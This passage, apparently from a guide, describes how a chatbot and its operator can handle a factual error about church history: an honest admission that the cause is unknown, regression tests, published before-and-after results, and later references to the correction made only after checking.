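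In its reply, the chatbot admits that the cause is unknown, since a made-up cause would be a second error. It also leaves out "this won't happen again", because correcting a chatbot in one conversation doesn't normally change what it tells other people, or even the same person next month. Offering to check the other dates is safer, since the chatbot can do that immediately.

The operator is responsible for most of step four. It can add the question to the tests it runs before each update, then publish the wrong answer, the correction and the test results from before and after the fix. The tests should cover the subject on which users suspect slant, which for the Catholic user is church history. Having Catholics choose some of the questions would help, because a suspicious user may not believe a test that the operator designed and marked itself.

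For step six, the chatbot needs a record of the earlier conversation and the user's permission to keep it. When the user next asks about the church, it could begin, "Last time I gave you the wrong date for the celibacy rule, so I've checked this answer against the council's own text." It should write that only if it has checked.
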